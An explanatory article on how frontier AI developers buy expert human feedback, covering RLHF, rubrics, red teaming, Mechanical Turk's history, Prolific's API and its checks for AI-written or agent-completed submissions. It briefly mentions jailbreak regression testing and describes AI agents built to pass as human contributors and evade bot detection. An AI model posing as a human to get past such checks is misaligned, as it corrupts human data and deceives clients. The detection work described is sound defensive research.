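# How expert human feedback for frontier AI models is sourced through platforms and APIs

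## What expert human feedback is and how it is bought

Expert human feedback is writing and judgement that AI developers buy from people to train and test their models. For example, a doctor might mark a chatbot's advice about a rash, a lawyer might pick the better of two draft contracts, or a programmer might write the code that a model should have written. Developers also use feedback from ordinary users when they want to know what the public thinks of a model's answers. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) buy much of this work from outside firms that recruit, check and pay the people and deliver the results. Vendors and researchers call these people annotators, labellers, participants, experts or crowd workers; *contributor* here means any of them. The *client* is the developer or researcher who orders the work, and the *vendor* is the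 firm that supplies the contributors or the data they produce.

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This stage, pre-training, gives the model broad abilities but leaves it prone to repeat whatever the text contained, including harmful and biased speech, as Coyne points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Developers then reshape the model in a second stage, post-training. They use most human feedback in this stage and some more when they test the result. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card is more than two hundred pages long, but its section on these workers is two sentences long and names no platform.

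### What people still do

Some contributors write example answers. The client supplies a prompt, the contributor writes the reply a good assistant would give, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. OpenAI says the training data for GPT-5.6 includes material from human trainers. Writing a good answer from scratch is slow and takes more skill than judging one. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, which partly explains why comparison became the standard form of feedback.

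Records of such comparisons are called preference data. Developers use them in training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne breaks into four steps. First, contributors rank different answers to a prompt. If several people ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

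Fitting the reward model usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Lambert objects that a single number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the contributor's culture and the design of the comparison screen. An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so contributors had to favor one answer; other interfaces allow ties. Developers generally reduce both kinds of record to one chosen and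 one rejected answer before training.

Many comparisons don't need a person. If a prompt asks for a reply in lower case, a few lines of code can check which answer complies. Models also rank answers for training other models. This is far cheaper than human ranking, and Coyne cites early studies in which it worked about as well, or better. Paying a person makes most sense when no program can check the answer and the developer has some reason to distrust a model's assessment of it.

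One way to get more from experts' limited time is to have them write a rubric, a list of criteria, usually with points, for grading an answer. A physician's rubric might add five points for advice to call an ambulance and subtract three for a wrong dose. A model can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers, and the totals can serve as test results or as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of machine-generated rubrics, used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, for both testing and reinforcement learning.

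A rubric may not capture everything the expert knows. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged work on 30 legal tasks by rubric and by comparison. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality for each task, so they knew the intended order in advance. The lawyers supplied 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. Rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, averaged 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores, and comparing took less than half the time. The gap was smaller for how often individual judgements put the intended better document ahead, at 0.669 for comparisons and 0.542 for rubric scores. The result also depends on the rubrics that came with the tasks and on quality differences that the researchers created themselves. Still, it gives reason to doubt that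 an expert's checklist is as good as the expert's own judgement. Rubrics do keep one advantage, which is that they show how a brief did on each criterion, while a ranking does not show why it lost.

Other contributors do red teaming, or adversarial testing, in which they try to get a model to behave in dangerous or forbidden ways so that the developer can train against the attacks that worked. After the developer fixes a weakness, the same attack can be used to check that the fix still holds. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes regression tests against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods, alongside new rounds of automated attacks.

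Contributors also evaluate finished systems by talking with a model or grading its work, which gives the developer a score or grounds for a decision about release. One vendor, Prolific, advertises nearly all of these services on its sales page *The human intelligence layer for frontier AI*, from rubric design and preference data to tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Some work at the margins of this market is ordinary software engineering. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, developers have outsourced much of the work of building practice environments, such as copies of existing websites on which a model learns to use a computer.

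### From a request to a file of answers

Suppose a developer wants 400 nurses in four countries to compare a model's answers about wound care. The supply chain has five steps.

1. **Select.** The client sets filters, conditions such as profession or language that a contributor must meet to see the task.
2. **Stratify.** The client fixes a number for each group, here 100 nurses per country. Without those numbers the country with the most registered nurses would fill the sample.
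3. **Verify.** The vendor checks that each person is who they claim to be and holds the qualification.
4. **Assign.** The vendor or its software decides which nurse sees which pair of answers, and how many nurses judge the same pair.
5. **Deliver.** The client receives the judgements, often under an identification number in place of a name, and the vendor pays the nurses.

The order is looser in practice, since vendors do much of the verification before any client asks. In Asplund's interview *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, for example, White said Prolific had about 200,000 people in its active pool and about two million more on a waiting list, who had passed an initial screening but would face full checks before joining.

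An application programming interface (API) is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another to get a service. Cloud firms rent out computing this way, and a vendor with an API lets clients recruit people in the same way. The client's program specifies the participant filters, the number of people, the pay and the task, and later collects the data. The client's staff don't have to interview people, draw up contracts or deal with late payments. White told Asplund that frontier developers were the main users of Prolific's API, and that they could request ten participants one day and a thousand the next.

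### Three ways of buying

Self-service platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific give the client access to people. The client sets the participant filters and the pay, posts the task, and handles the submitted work.

Marketplaces such as Mercor recruit and vet professionals with particular credentials, and clients then hire them by the hour or by the project. Handshake, which began as a recruiting network for universities, also sells expert work. It estimates that 60% to 70% of what clients spend goes directly to the contractors, according to Sacra's short market note *Handshake's move to own labeling infrastructure*.

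In a managed service, the vendor runs the work and delivers finished data, and the client may never learn who produced it. Surge AI and Scale AI are the best-known vendors that work this way.

White argues that self-service is faster and more open. She says Prolific fills complex AI studies in hours or even minutes, while managed services take weeks or months and often operate as a "black box". She was describing her competitors, and the comparison is not quite like for like, because part of those weeks goes on settling what the client wants, which a self-service client has to do alone. Lambert's description of a typical contract suggests this is a lot of work. The contract costs about $500,000 for several batches of data, and the client throws out much of the early batches as goals and methods narrow. After signing, the client and vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task, which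 outsiders normally never see. A client with enough money may still not get a contract, because vendors are short of supply and favour big budgets and known brands.

These categories overlap. Prolific also offers managed services to clients who want more help, and large developers buy in several ways at once. Sacra's *Human Data Vendors as Infrastructure*, another brief market note, describes developers who use one vendor for general validation and multilingual work, another for doctoral-level tasks and a third for closely managed, high-stakes work. Many developers also have their own contributors, but White said they still use outside providers when they want a second opinion on an internal result or need a group of people their own pool lacks.

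### Checking people the client never meets

A client who cannot watch the work has to infer its quality from the data. One way to do this is with gold tasks, whose correct answers are already known. The vendor mixes them, unmarked, with the other tasks, and a contributor who keeps getting them wrong is probably careless or lacks the knowledge they claimed.

Another tool needs no answer key. The client gives the same task to several contributors and measures their agreement, how often they independently reach the same judgement. Say two contributors each judge 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80. Some of that is luck. If each picked the left-hand answer half the time without reading, both would pick left on 25% of the pairs and both would pick right on another 25%, so they would agree on half. Cohen's kappa, written k, takes the luck out:

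k = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

The two contributors have covered 60% of the distance from guesswork to perfect agreement.

The correction matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a client pays two contributors to flag dangerous model answers, and each flags 10 out of the same 100, but never the same one. They still agree on the 80 answers that neither flagged, so raw agreement is again 80%. But the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

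A high kappa does not prove that judgments are good. Yang and colleagues warn that judges may converge on surface cues only loosely tied to the quality they are supposed to measure, as when two tired contributors agree because both prefer the longer answer.

### What the judgement is for

Agreement is not always desirable. Coyne distinguishes three roles a contributor's judgement can play, and each calls for different people and checks.

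In the role of *extension*, contributors answer as the developer would with unlimited time. The right contributor reproduces the developer's judgement, and the developer may freely overrule them. Gold tasks written by the developer suit this role well. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF. Its researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cutoff for contributors.

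In the role of *evidence*, contributors know something that the developer does not. If it is a fact such as the correct dose of a medicine, the developer needs experts, and agreement among them suggests that they are converging on the truth. If it is a fact about a community, such as whether people find it offensive when a model repeats the words of a popular song, the developer needs a representative sample and should expect disagreement. A majority vote would hide the fact that 30% of people were offended, which is what the developer needs to learn.

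When contributors have *authority*, they settle a question because of who they are, like a small legislature for the public. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Contributors have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer accepts their decision as binding. One objection is that people whom the developer selects, instructs and pays cannot have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then keep them at arm's length. This analogy is a little generous, because an agency is usually backed by a statute, while a panel of contributors depends on orders that the client need not repeat. Vendors' pools also consist of people who chose to sign up, so they are not a random selection of the population.

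So the question "is this answer harmful?" might go to contributors trained in company policy, to toxicologists, or to a cross-section of a country, and each group would be recruited with very different filters. Combining these roles can ruin the data. If a client wants the public's view but removes contributors for disagreeing with the developer, the sample no longer represents the public. Coyne also warns that a developer can present its choices as those of experts or the public while keeping control, and so appear to shed responsibility for the harm its model does. He proposes a separate process for each quality a developer wants to instil, which costs more than a single process.

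Many clients don't specify whose standards contributors should apply. OpenAI instructed InstructGPT's contributors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't specify in that passage whether to apply OpenAI's standards, their own or the public's. Coyne suspects that instructions like these account for some of the low agreement often reported in RLHF studies.

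## Mechanical Turk and Prolific: requesting people through an API

Programs have been able to request human judgement since at least November 2005, when Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, the best-known early marketplace for such requests. Amazon's launch text, which Battelle (2005) quoted on his blog, proposed reversing the usual roles of people and computers, so that "a computer program could ask a human being to perform a task". The service is named after a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, which hid a human chess master inside. Amazon's slogan was "artificial artificial intelligence". MIT Technology Review's *Pennies for Web Jobs* (2006) reports that Luis Felipe Cabrera, a vice president at the company, used it on stage in March 2006.

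Amazon first built the system for its own work. Cabrera and his colleague Jeff Barr, writing in ACM Queue in 2006, describe early jobs such as settling conflicts in merchants' product data, telling whether a scanned Japanese page ran vertically or horizontally, and picking the best photograph of a business's street address. Demand could surge by millions of tasks one day and shift to a different kind of work the next, so Amazon could not sensibly hire staff for it. Each task also required little or no background. Expert feedback often requires more, as when a lawyer comparing two draft contracts needs to know what the deal is.

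### A task on Mechanical Turk

Amazon called the unit of work a human intelligence task, or HIT. Its *Creating HITs* defines a HIT as a question "your application asks and a worker answers". Amazon called the contributor a "worker" and the client a "requester". The client's program sent a title, a description, the question and a reward, with ten cents written as "0.10". In 2006 the reward could be as low as one cent. The client had to deposit the full amount in advance, plus 10% for Amazon.

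Other fields controlled who could answer and how many people would. A client could attach up to ten qualifications, according to *create-hit*, Amazon's reference page for this request. A qualification might be a country, a test score or a record of past success, and the client could hide the task from anyone who lacked it. The client also chose the number of assignments, which was the number of people who would separately answer the same question. Amazon never gave the same person a task twice.

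Contributors and clients both had time limits. In an example from Amazon's *HIT attributes*, a contributor had 300 seconds to finish a task before it passed to someone else. The client set a delay after which any work it had not reviewed counted as approved.

The client's program then collected the answers and approved or rejected each one. Approval released the payment. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman explain in *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (2016) that clients could reject work for any reason, and that rejected work earned nothing. Barr and Cabrera write that, for the client's software, the process was much like a remote procedure call, which runs a function on another machine.

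### Asking several people the same question

A client who knows nothing about the person answering can reduce the risk of a wrong answer by asking more than one person. In Barr and Cabrera's example, the client sends the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" to five people and accepts an answer as soon as three agree on it.

The arithmetic is simplest with three. Suppose each contributor is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so that one person's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

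0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Tripling the wage bill cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Five contributors would raise accuracy to 94.2%.

If the three contributors always make the same mistakes, however, they are all right 80% of the time and all wrong the other 20%. The majority is then also right 80% of the time, so the client gains no accuracy by paying for three answers instead of one.

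Real cases usually fall in between. Suppose one picture in ten shows a wolf that everyone labels a dog, and each contributor labels the other pictures correctly eight times in nine. Each person is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three now gets 86.9% of the pictures right, and adding more contributors can't raise that above 90%. Worse, the client sees all the contributors agree on the wrong label for every wolf. The same could happen with nurses who all trained under an outdated guideline, and filtering for nurses would not prevent it.

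Voting also helps only when contributors are right more often than wrong. If each has a 40% chance of getting a difficult yes-or-no question right, a majority of three gets it right about 35% of the time, worse than asking one person. This is a good reason to pay for one specialist instead of a crowd.

Barr and Cabrera suggest that when no majority emerges, the task is often ambiguous. But five people who can answer only yes or no always produce a majority. Ambiguity then shows up as a three-to-two split, and a program that saves only the winning answer loses that information.

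Amazon later built such checks into the request. In one example from Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases*, a client wants contributors to screen photographs for inappropriate content. Each batch has 20 photographs, five of which are gold tasks. Three people screen each batch, and Amazon's software measures their agreement on the other 15 photographs, ignoring anyone who gets fewer than four of the five gold tasks right. With only five gold tasks, a contributor who is right 80% of the time would fail the check about 26% of the time, and someone guessing between two labels would pass about 19% of the time.

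None of this works for open-ended tasks, since two good translators will rarely write the same sentence. Some clients handled translation with two tasks, one to translate the text and another to check the result. Barr and Cabrera write that many people who can verify a translation could not have produced it.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

The practice of requesting people through an API has outlasted Mechanical Turk. Scale AI began in 2016 as Scale API, which offered programmers human labour through a similar interface, and later became a large supplier of finished data. Amazon, which still advertised Mechanical Turk as "Human intelligence through an API", stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and closed the service on 30 September. Amazon Web Services gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), though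 AI systems had by then taken over some of the simple tasks once done through the marketplace.

Krista Pawloski, who began working on Mechanical Turk in 2008, offers another explanation in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* (2026), an essay for the magazine In These Times. She thinks Amazon had been quietly withdrawing for years while competitors, including Prolific and Mercor, took its market share. The two explanations are compatible. Demand moved towards work that needed particular people, and Amazon had designed its marketplace for work that almost anyone could do.

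More than 500,000 people had once signed up for Mechanical Turk. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that many of them learned of the closure from each other. Krystal Kauffman, who had relied on the site for full-time work, writes that only a fraction of users saw the banner announcing it, and that Amazon sent its email on 27 August, about a month before the end. Under Amazon's closing terms, clients had until 30 October to approve or reject the remaining work, and anything they ignored counted as approved (*Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026).

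### A request to Prolific, field by field

Prolific's API does a similar job but offers many more controls. The client's program first fetches the list of filters, which Prolific advertises as more than 300. Prolific's *Finding the right participants* describes two types. A *select* filter lets the client pick from a fixed list, such as first languages, and a *range* filter lets it set a minimum, a maximum or both, for example for age.

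The program then sends a request to create a study, Prolific's word for a task open to contributors. These are the main fields in the documented example:

| Field | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 500 | How many submissions the client wants |
| Estimated time | 1 | Length of the task in minutes |
| Reward | 13 | Pay per submission, in cents or pence |
| Filter | handedness: 2 | Who can take part |
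| Submissions per person | 1 | Whether anyone can take part twice |
| Completion code | ABC123, manual review | What happens when a contributor finishes |

The request also includes a web address, because the task itself usually runs on the client's own site. The filter value is a code that the program must look up. Elsewhere on the page, Prolific uses the same code in a saved set of filters with the name "Ambidextrous teenagers", so the example is presumably a search for 500 ambidextrous people. (The ages in that saved set appear to run from 19 to 22, which is a small lesson in checking what a saved filter contains.)

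The example pays 13 pence or cents for one minute, which is £7.80 or $7.80 an hour, depending on the currency of the client's account. Prolific sets a minimum of £6 or $8 an hour and recommends at least £9 or $12, so £7.80 would be allowed but below the recommendation, while $7.80 would be under the minimum. The sample request in Prolific's beginner's guide pays 10 for a minute, which is exactly the minimum in pounds and too little in dollars. These numbers are placeholders and are little evidence of what clients really pay, but they show how easy it is to overlook the hourly wage when filling in the reward field. To meet the recommendation for a one-minute task, a client would enter 15 for pence or 20 for cents.

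The example costs 65.00 in rewards plus Prolific's fee. The hourly rate depends on the client's own estimate of the time, and if the task takes ninety seconds, contributors earn 5.20 an hour. Prolific does protect slow contributors from very tight deadlines. Prolific's *Create a draft study* says the time limit in minutes must be at least two plus twice the estimate plus twice the square root of the estimate, which is 6 minutes for a one-minute task and about 73 minutes for a half-hour one.

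The first request creates only a draft, and a second publishes it, so the client has a chance to catch mistakes before anyone sees the study. The client can also add weights to a filter to control how places are divided among groups. For the 400 nurses in the earlier example, it would give the four countries equal weights. Another setting trades speed against naivety, which is roughly how new the contributors are to such studies. When it is set to zero, everyone eligible gets access at once.

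When contributors finish, they enter a completion code or the client's site sends them back with one. Each code can trigger an action: approving the work and paying immediately, holding the work for review, asking the contributor to withdraw the submission, or adding the contributor to a saved group. A client can use separate codes for people who finished, people who failed an attention check and people who declined to consent.

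Clients on Prolific decide whether to approve work, but they have less freedom to reject it than on Mechanical Turk. Prolific describes rejection as a remedy for negligent work, such as submissions that fail attention checks, and its documentation refers to a limit on how many submissions a client may reject. On request, Prolific will turn on a trial feature that automatically rejects exceptionally fast work, and these rejections do not count towards the limit.

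According to Prolific's *Introduction*, a program can also pay bonuses for good work, exchange messages with contributors, manage saved groups and receive notices of events, such as a change in a study's status. A client could therefore give a bonus to the forty nurses who did best on gold tasks, save them as a group and open next week's study to them alone. The client's program cannot add money to the account, so somebody still has to do that on the website.

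### Whether enough people exist

A valid request can still be impossible to fill. Prolific's website gives a pool of more than 300,000 active participants, against the 200,000 or so that White mentioned to Asplund. Suppose a client applies three filters, which 10%, 20% and 5% of the pool pass. If the traits are independent of each other, the number left is

300,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 300

That is too few for 500 places, even if every one of them sees the study and accepts.

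Traits are often not independent, so multiplying their percentages can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the 10% work in health care, the 20% live in a certain country and the 5% hold a nursing qualification. If everyone with the qualification also works in health care, the health-care filter removes nobody else and about 3,000 people remain. Other combinations match nobody, such as surgeons under 30 with 20 years' experience. A client planning a narrow study should get a count of the people who pass all the filters.

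With only 300 people available, the client can drop a filter, settle for fewer places or let people submit more than once. Repeat submissions can fill all 500 places, but the data will come from at most 300 people. If the client removes the cap on submissions altogether, one quick contributor could in principle supply most of the data. Repeats may be fine when each submission covers a different pair of answers, but they defeat the purpose of a majority vote, which relies on people making mistakes independently.

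### The argument about hiding people

Sara Saab and Enzo Blindow, Prolific's vice presidents for product and for data and AI, argued for this approach in *The Secret Engine of AI*, an October 2025 podcast episode sponsored by Prolific. They argue that technologists want to remove people from the process to gain speed, but that systems that behave differently from one run to the next need more human oversight than older software did. A model can top technical tests and still be awkward to use, and optimising for those tests may make it worse at natural conversation or at handling cultural differences. Different groups of people also have very different experiences of the same model, which Prolific tries to measure with its HUMAINE ranking. Saab and Blindow propose putting "well-treated, verified, diversely demographic humans behind an API", as the episode's description phrases it, so that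 human feedback becomes as easy to obtain as any other infrastructure.

The argument is strongest on convenience. A developer who can get 500 people's opinions by this afternoon will probably ask for them more often than one who must first negotiate a contract. But Prolific contributors are protected by company policies, such as the minimum wage, the limit on rejections and the identity checks. The API itself doesn't ensure that people are treated well or verified, and Mechanical Turk had one too. Prolific could change any of these policies without changing its API.

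Irani criticises the interface itself for hiding workers from employers. In *Turkopticon*, a paper on Mechanical Turk, she and Silberman argue that human computation "currently relies on worker invisibility". In *Difference and Dependence among Digital Workers* (2015), she observes that a contributor might work for hundreds of employers in a year without meeting any of them, and that employers can use these workers through software without interacting with them. To the programmer, a person then looks like another piece of computation. Irani also argues in *The cultural work of microwork* (2015) that such systems help to produce the difference between "innovative" and "menial" labourers. On this view, someone who sends a thousand tasks through an API can feel like an engineer building a product, even though they are also an employer who owes wages for each task.

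Amazon hardly disputed the description. Barr and Cabrera wrote that the service presented "a mechanical front to conceal, or abstract" the human intelligence inside. Abstraction is good practice in software, because a programmer should be able to sort a list without knowing how the sorting works. But here it conceals people, who may have grounds to complain about their pay.

This did most harm when clients rejected work. Silberman's *ig metall talk* explains that clients didn't have to give contributors a reason for refusing to pay or answer their emails. Amazon lost nothing when work was rejected, because it charged clients for posting tasks. Clients also used approval rates, the share of a person's work that earlier clients had paid for, to decide who could see new tasks. A contributor whose work was rejected could therefore lose future work as well as the day's pay. For example, if one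 client wrongly rejects a batch of 100 tasks from someone with 900 approvals and no rejections, that person's approval rate falls to 90%. To reach 95%, they need another 1,000 approvals in a row, all from clients who accept people below 95%.

Contributors had no matching record of clients. Amazon kept statistics on clients, but Barr and Cabrera acknowledged in 2006 that it did not share them with outsiders. Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon to fill that gap. Pawloski dates it to a class project in 2008, while Irani gives 2009 in a later history of the project. *Becoming the Super Turker* (2020) describes how contributors used it to rate each client out of five for pay, speed of payment, communication and fairness. They could check the ratings before accepting a task.

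Turkopticon grew from software into an organisation run by contributors. Pawloski, one of its lead organisers from 2020, says it has gathered more than half a million client reviews and helped over 1,000 people overturn mistaken suspensions. Kauffman, also an organiser, describes mass rejections of finished work, suspensions by faulty algorithms and bans on people just for sharing an internet address, including members of the same household. Reviews could steer people away from a bad client but could not make the client pay. Clients also used pseudonyms, which must have made it easier to escape a bad reputation.

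According to Kauffman, Amazon and its supporters replied that the company never meant Mechanical Turk to be a full-time job and that people chose to accept the pay. She rejects this argument, saying she had no meaningful choice. The work suited people who had to stay at home, such as Kauffman, who started after a serious illness, and Pawloski, who started during maternity leave. Even someone who freely chose the work could fairly complain about a client who kept the results and refused to pay for them.

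### What does not fit in the answer

The interface can also keep the client from learning what an expert thinks. Suppose one of the nurses judging wound-care advice thinks both answers are unsafe because neither tells the patient to have the wound examined. If the form offers only "A is better" and "B is better", she has to pick one or give up the task. If she picks one, the client sees her preference but doesn't learn that she thought both answers were unsafe.

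Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* includes a case where this can happen even though the client invites comments. Contributors put a product in a category, add tags and may write comments on the task. Amazon's software compares only the categories, and sends the task to a third person if the first two disagree. A contributor who chose the expected category but commented that the categories overlapped would count as agreeing, and the comment would have no effect unless somebody read it.

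On Prolific, the nurse could message the client, but the message would arrive separately from her answer, and a program that processes only the answers would treat her forced choice like any other. The standard fields also have no place for her to propose a higher price or ask what the client will use her judgement for. On Mechanical Turk, contributors often did not know who the client was. Pawloski once spent a day saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times for a client who gave no company name, so she inferred for herself who it was.

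A client usually controls the task page, so it can avoid some of this by adding "neither", "I can't tell" and a box for reasons. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) tested the value of reasons by asking people on Mechanical Turk to explain their ratings of how relevant web pages were to a search topic. Across more than 10,000 judgements, they found that asking for a rationale made the ratings more reliable and made it easier to see how each person had decided. Medical advice is much harder to judge than a web page, with more to explain and more to get wrong. Writing reasons would take the nurse longer than clicking, so the client would have to raise the time estimate and the reward, and then find someone qualified to read what she wrote.

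## Prolific's guarantee that contributors are human

A contributor's written reason for a choice is useful only if the contributor thought of it. A nurse could paste two wound-care answers into ChatGPT and submit its choice and explanation, and the client might well prefer her submission to a colleague's hurried but honest one. Prolific sells access to verified people, and since 31 March 2026 it has backed this with a "100% Human Guarantee", which gives clients double their money back, in credit, for certain machine-generated submissions.

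AI can enter the data in two ways. A real contributor can use a chatbot to produce some or all of an answer (AI assistance), or an AI agent can complete the whole task, clicking through the pages as a person would. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes an agent that someone sends to a single survey from one that maintains a platform account with no human help, which is much harder. Prolific's guarantee covers only agents. Its identity checks do little to prevent AI assistance, because a nurse who consults ChatGPT can still pass them with their own face and passport.

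### Getting into the pool

People who want to work on Prolific first join a waitlist. According to Haycraft Mee's *Setting standards for authentic human data collection* (2025), Prolific invites 13% of them, and 55% of those invited pass the entry checks, so about 7% of applicants get in.

An invited applicant photographs an identity document and records a selfie video, turning their head when told to. Onfido, a company owned by the identity firm Entrust, compares the face with the document. Prolific then checks the document against the date of birth, country and gender the person gave when joining the waitlist, and permanently bans anyone whose details don't match, according to its *Verification and onboarding guide*. *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025) gives a fraud rate below 0.1% for Entrust's technology and a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000. Both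 numbers cover impostors who get through, and don't measure how often the software rejects the right person.

Applicants also confirm a phone number and email address and complete a trial study. Prolific checks for hidden locations, duplicate accounts, rushed answers, failed attention checks and signs of AI use.

Prolific's stated number of checks has changed. Denison counted more than 50 in November 2025, and Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, still wrote "over 50" in the open letter *The AI agent debate in online research* on 19 May 2026. Prolific's current pages give more than 110. Haycraft Mee's article gives the same figure. It is dated September 2025 but describes the guarantee launched in March 2026, so Prolific must have revised it. The company keeps some checks secret, and outsiders can't tell whether it added about 60 checks or changed how it counts them.

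Prolific's estimate of AI use has fallen, too. Haycraft Mee cites an internal audit from September 2025 that flagged 0.99% of participants for AI-generated responses. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, updated on 26 March 2026, gives less than 0.1% for January 2026, though elsewhere it gives the rate of AI-assisted responding only as "below 1%". The tenfold drop could come from better screening or a change in the audit, and Prolific has not published the January report.

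### Checks after joining

Prolific sometimes asks contributors, without warning, to scan their faces again after they submit a task. They have one hour to begin and another hour to finish, according to Prolific's *Why have I been asked to recheck my identity?* Anyone who misses the deadline loses access to new studies until they repeat the phone check, the identity check and the trial study. If the new scan doesn't match their identity document, they may permanently lose their account, though they can withdraw the money in it.

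These rechecks make it risky to sell or lend an account. They do much less to stop an owner who runs an agent and keeps a phone nearby for the rechecks. Denison argues that using an agent wouldn't be profitable, because an account can take only one study at a time, very fast work risks rejection, and Prolific would notice an account that was active around the clock. These limits would keep an agent from earning more than a person, but its owner would be free to do something else, which is a strong incentive even at the same wage. Denison's better argument is that Prolific doesn't reveal all its detection methods, so anyone building an agent puts their account at risk with each trial run.

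Clients can add two further checks inside the task. Prolific introduced the LLM authenticity check in May 2025 for questions that contributors answer in their own words. It monitors more than 15 behaviours, such as pasting and switching browser tabs, and does not analyse the wording. The bot authenticity check, added in February 2026, works on every type of question and uses mouse movements, pacing and other signals to detect bots. Both are optional, although Prolific switches them on by default in AI Task Builder, its tool for setting up tasks.

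The last safeguard is a quality score based on clients' decisions. Rejections lower the score, and contributors with too many rejections lose access to studies, while the best contributors get priority. Denison writes that accumulated rejections will "quickly exclude" people who use ChatGPT without permission.

Clients almost never reject AI-assisted work on Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched contributors' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records and found that clients approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Clients paid in all 60 cases where the researchers could confirm that the instructions had banned AI. Prolific attributes its low overall rejection rate, 0.5% in 2025, to earlier screening. That may be right about careless work, but the AI-assisted submissions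 in this study had reached clients, who approved them about as often as other work.

### What the guarantee pays for

To qualify for the guarantee, a client must run the study in Qualtrics, LimeSurvey, Pavlovia or Task Builder and switch on the bot check, according to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* At launch, the guarantee covered only studies run in Qualtrics. Clients in Brazil, Italy and Spain are not eligible. The guarantee also does not cover a developer that uses the API to send contributors to a task on its own website, unless it moves the task to one of the four tools.

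When the bot check rates a submission "low authenticity", Prolific credits the client with twice its full cost, including the reward, the platform fee and any tax. If a submission cost £2, the client gets £4 in credit within 21 days without filing a claim. The client can spend the credit on more Prolific studies but can't take it as cash. Under Prolific's *100% Human Campaign Terms and Conditions*, the company's decisions are final, and it can change or cancel the offer at any time without notice.

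Prolific promises double the money back for "any AI agent our powerful study checks miss", but it pays only when its own bot check flags the submission. The guarantee therefore covers agents that got past the earlier checks and then failed this one. If an agent also passes the bot check, the client gets nothing, however strong the other evidence. Prolific won't accept a "mixed" rating, a flag from the LLM check or the client's own suspicion as proof, because it says other methods too often flag real people.

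If ten agents get into a study and the bot check catches seven, the client receives credit for those seven and can delete their responses. The other three stay in the data at full price, and the client doesn't know which they are. The guarantee therefore compensates clients only for the agents that do them the least harm. Prolific also has a potential conflict of interest, because it runs the detector and pays for each flag. Nothing suggests that it has made the detector lenient to save money, and a scandal would cost it far more than a few credits. However, the scheme provides no outside body for clients who disagree with the detector's results.

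*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes the test behind Prolific's confidence. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the company, recruited 125 people with high approval ratings and had five AI agents complete the same survey 25 times each. Four were commercial agents, and Prolific's engineers had built the fifth to avoid detection. The bot check identified every person and every agent correctly. Agents passed ordinary attention checks 68% of the time. Three visual illusions caught all the agents but also flagged 29% of the people.

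A perfect score on 125 people does not rule out errors. A check that wrongly flagged 2.4% of people like these would have about a 5% chance (0.976¹²⁵) of making no mistakes on 125 of them. The result for agents is harder to generalise, because the test covered only five designs and 25 runs of one agent tend to resemble each other. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) concludes that nobody has independently validated platforms' countermeasures against determined opponents. Prolific has not released its detector to outside researchers. This is reasonable, since publishing it would help cheats, but it means clients have to take the company's word for the "100%".

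### Precision and recall

For the LLM check, Prolific's headline figure is 98.7% precision. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of AI-assisted responses that get a flag:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all AI-assisted responses

A cautious detector can have high precision and low recall. If it flags only one response, which begins "As an AI language model", its precision is probably 100%, but it may have missed every other AI-written response.

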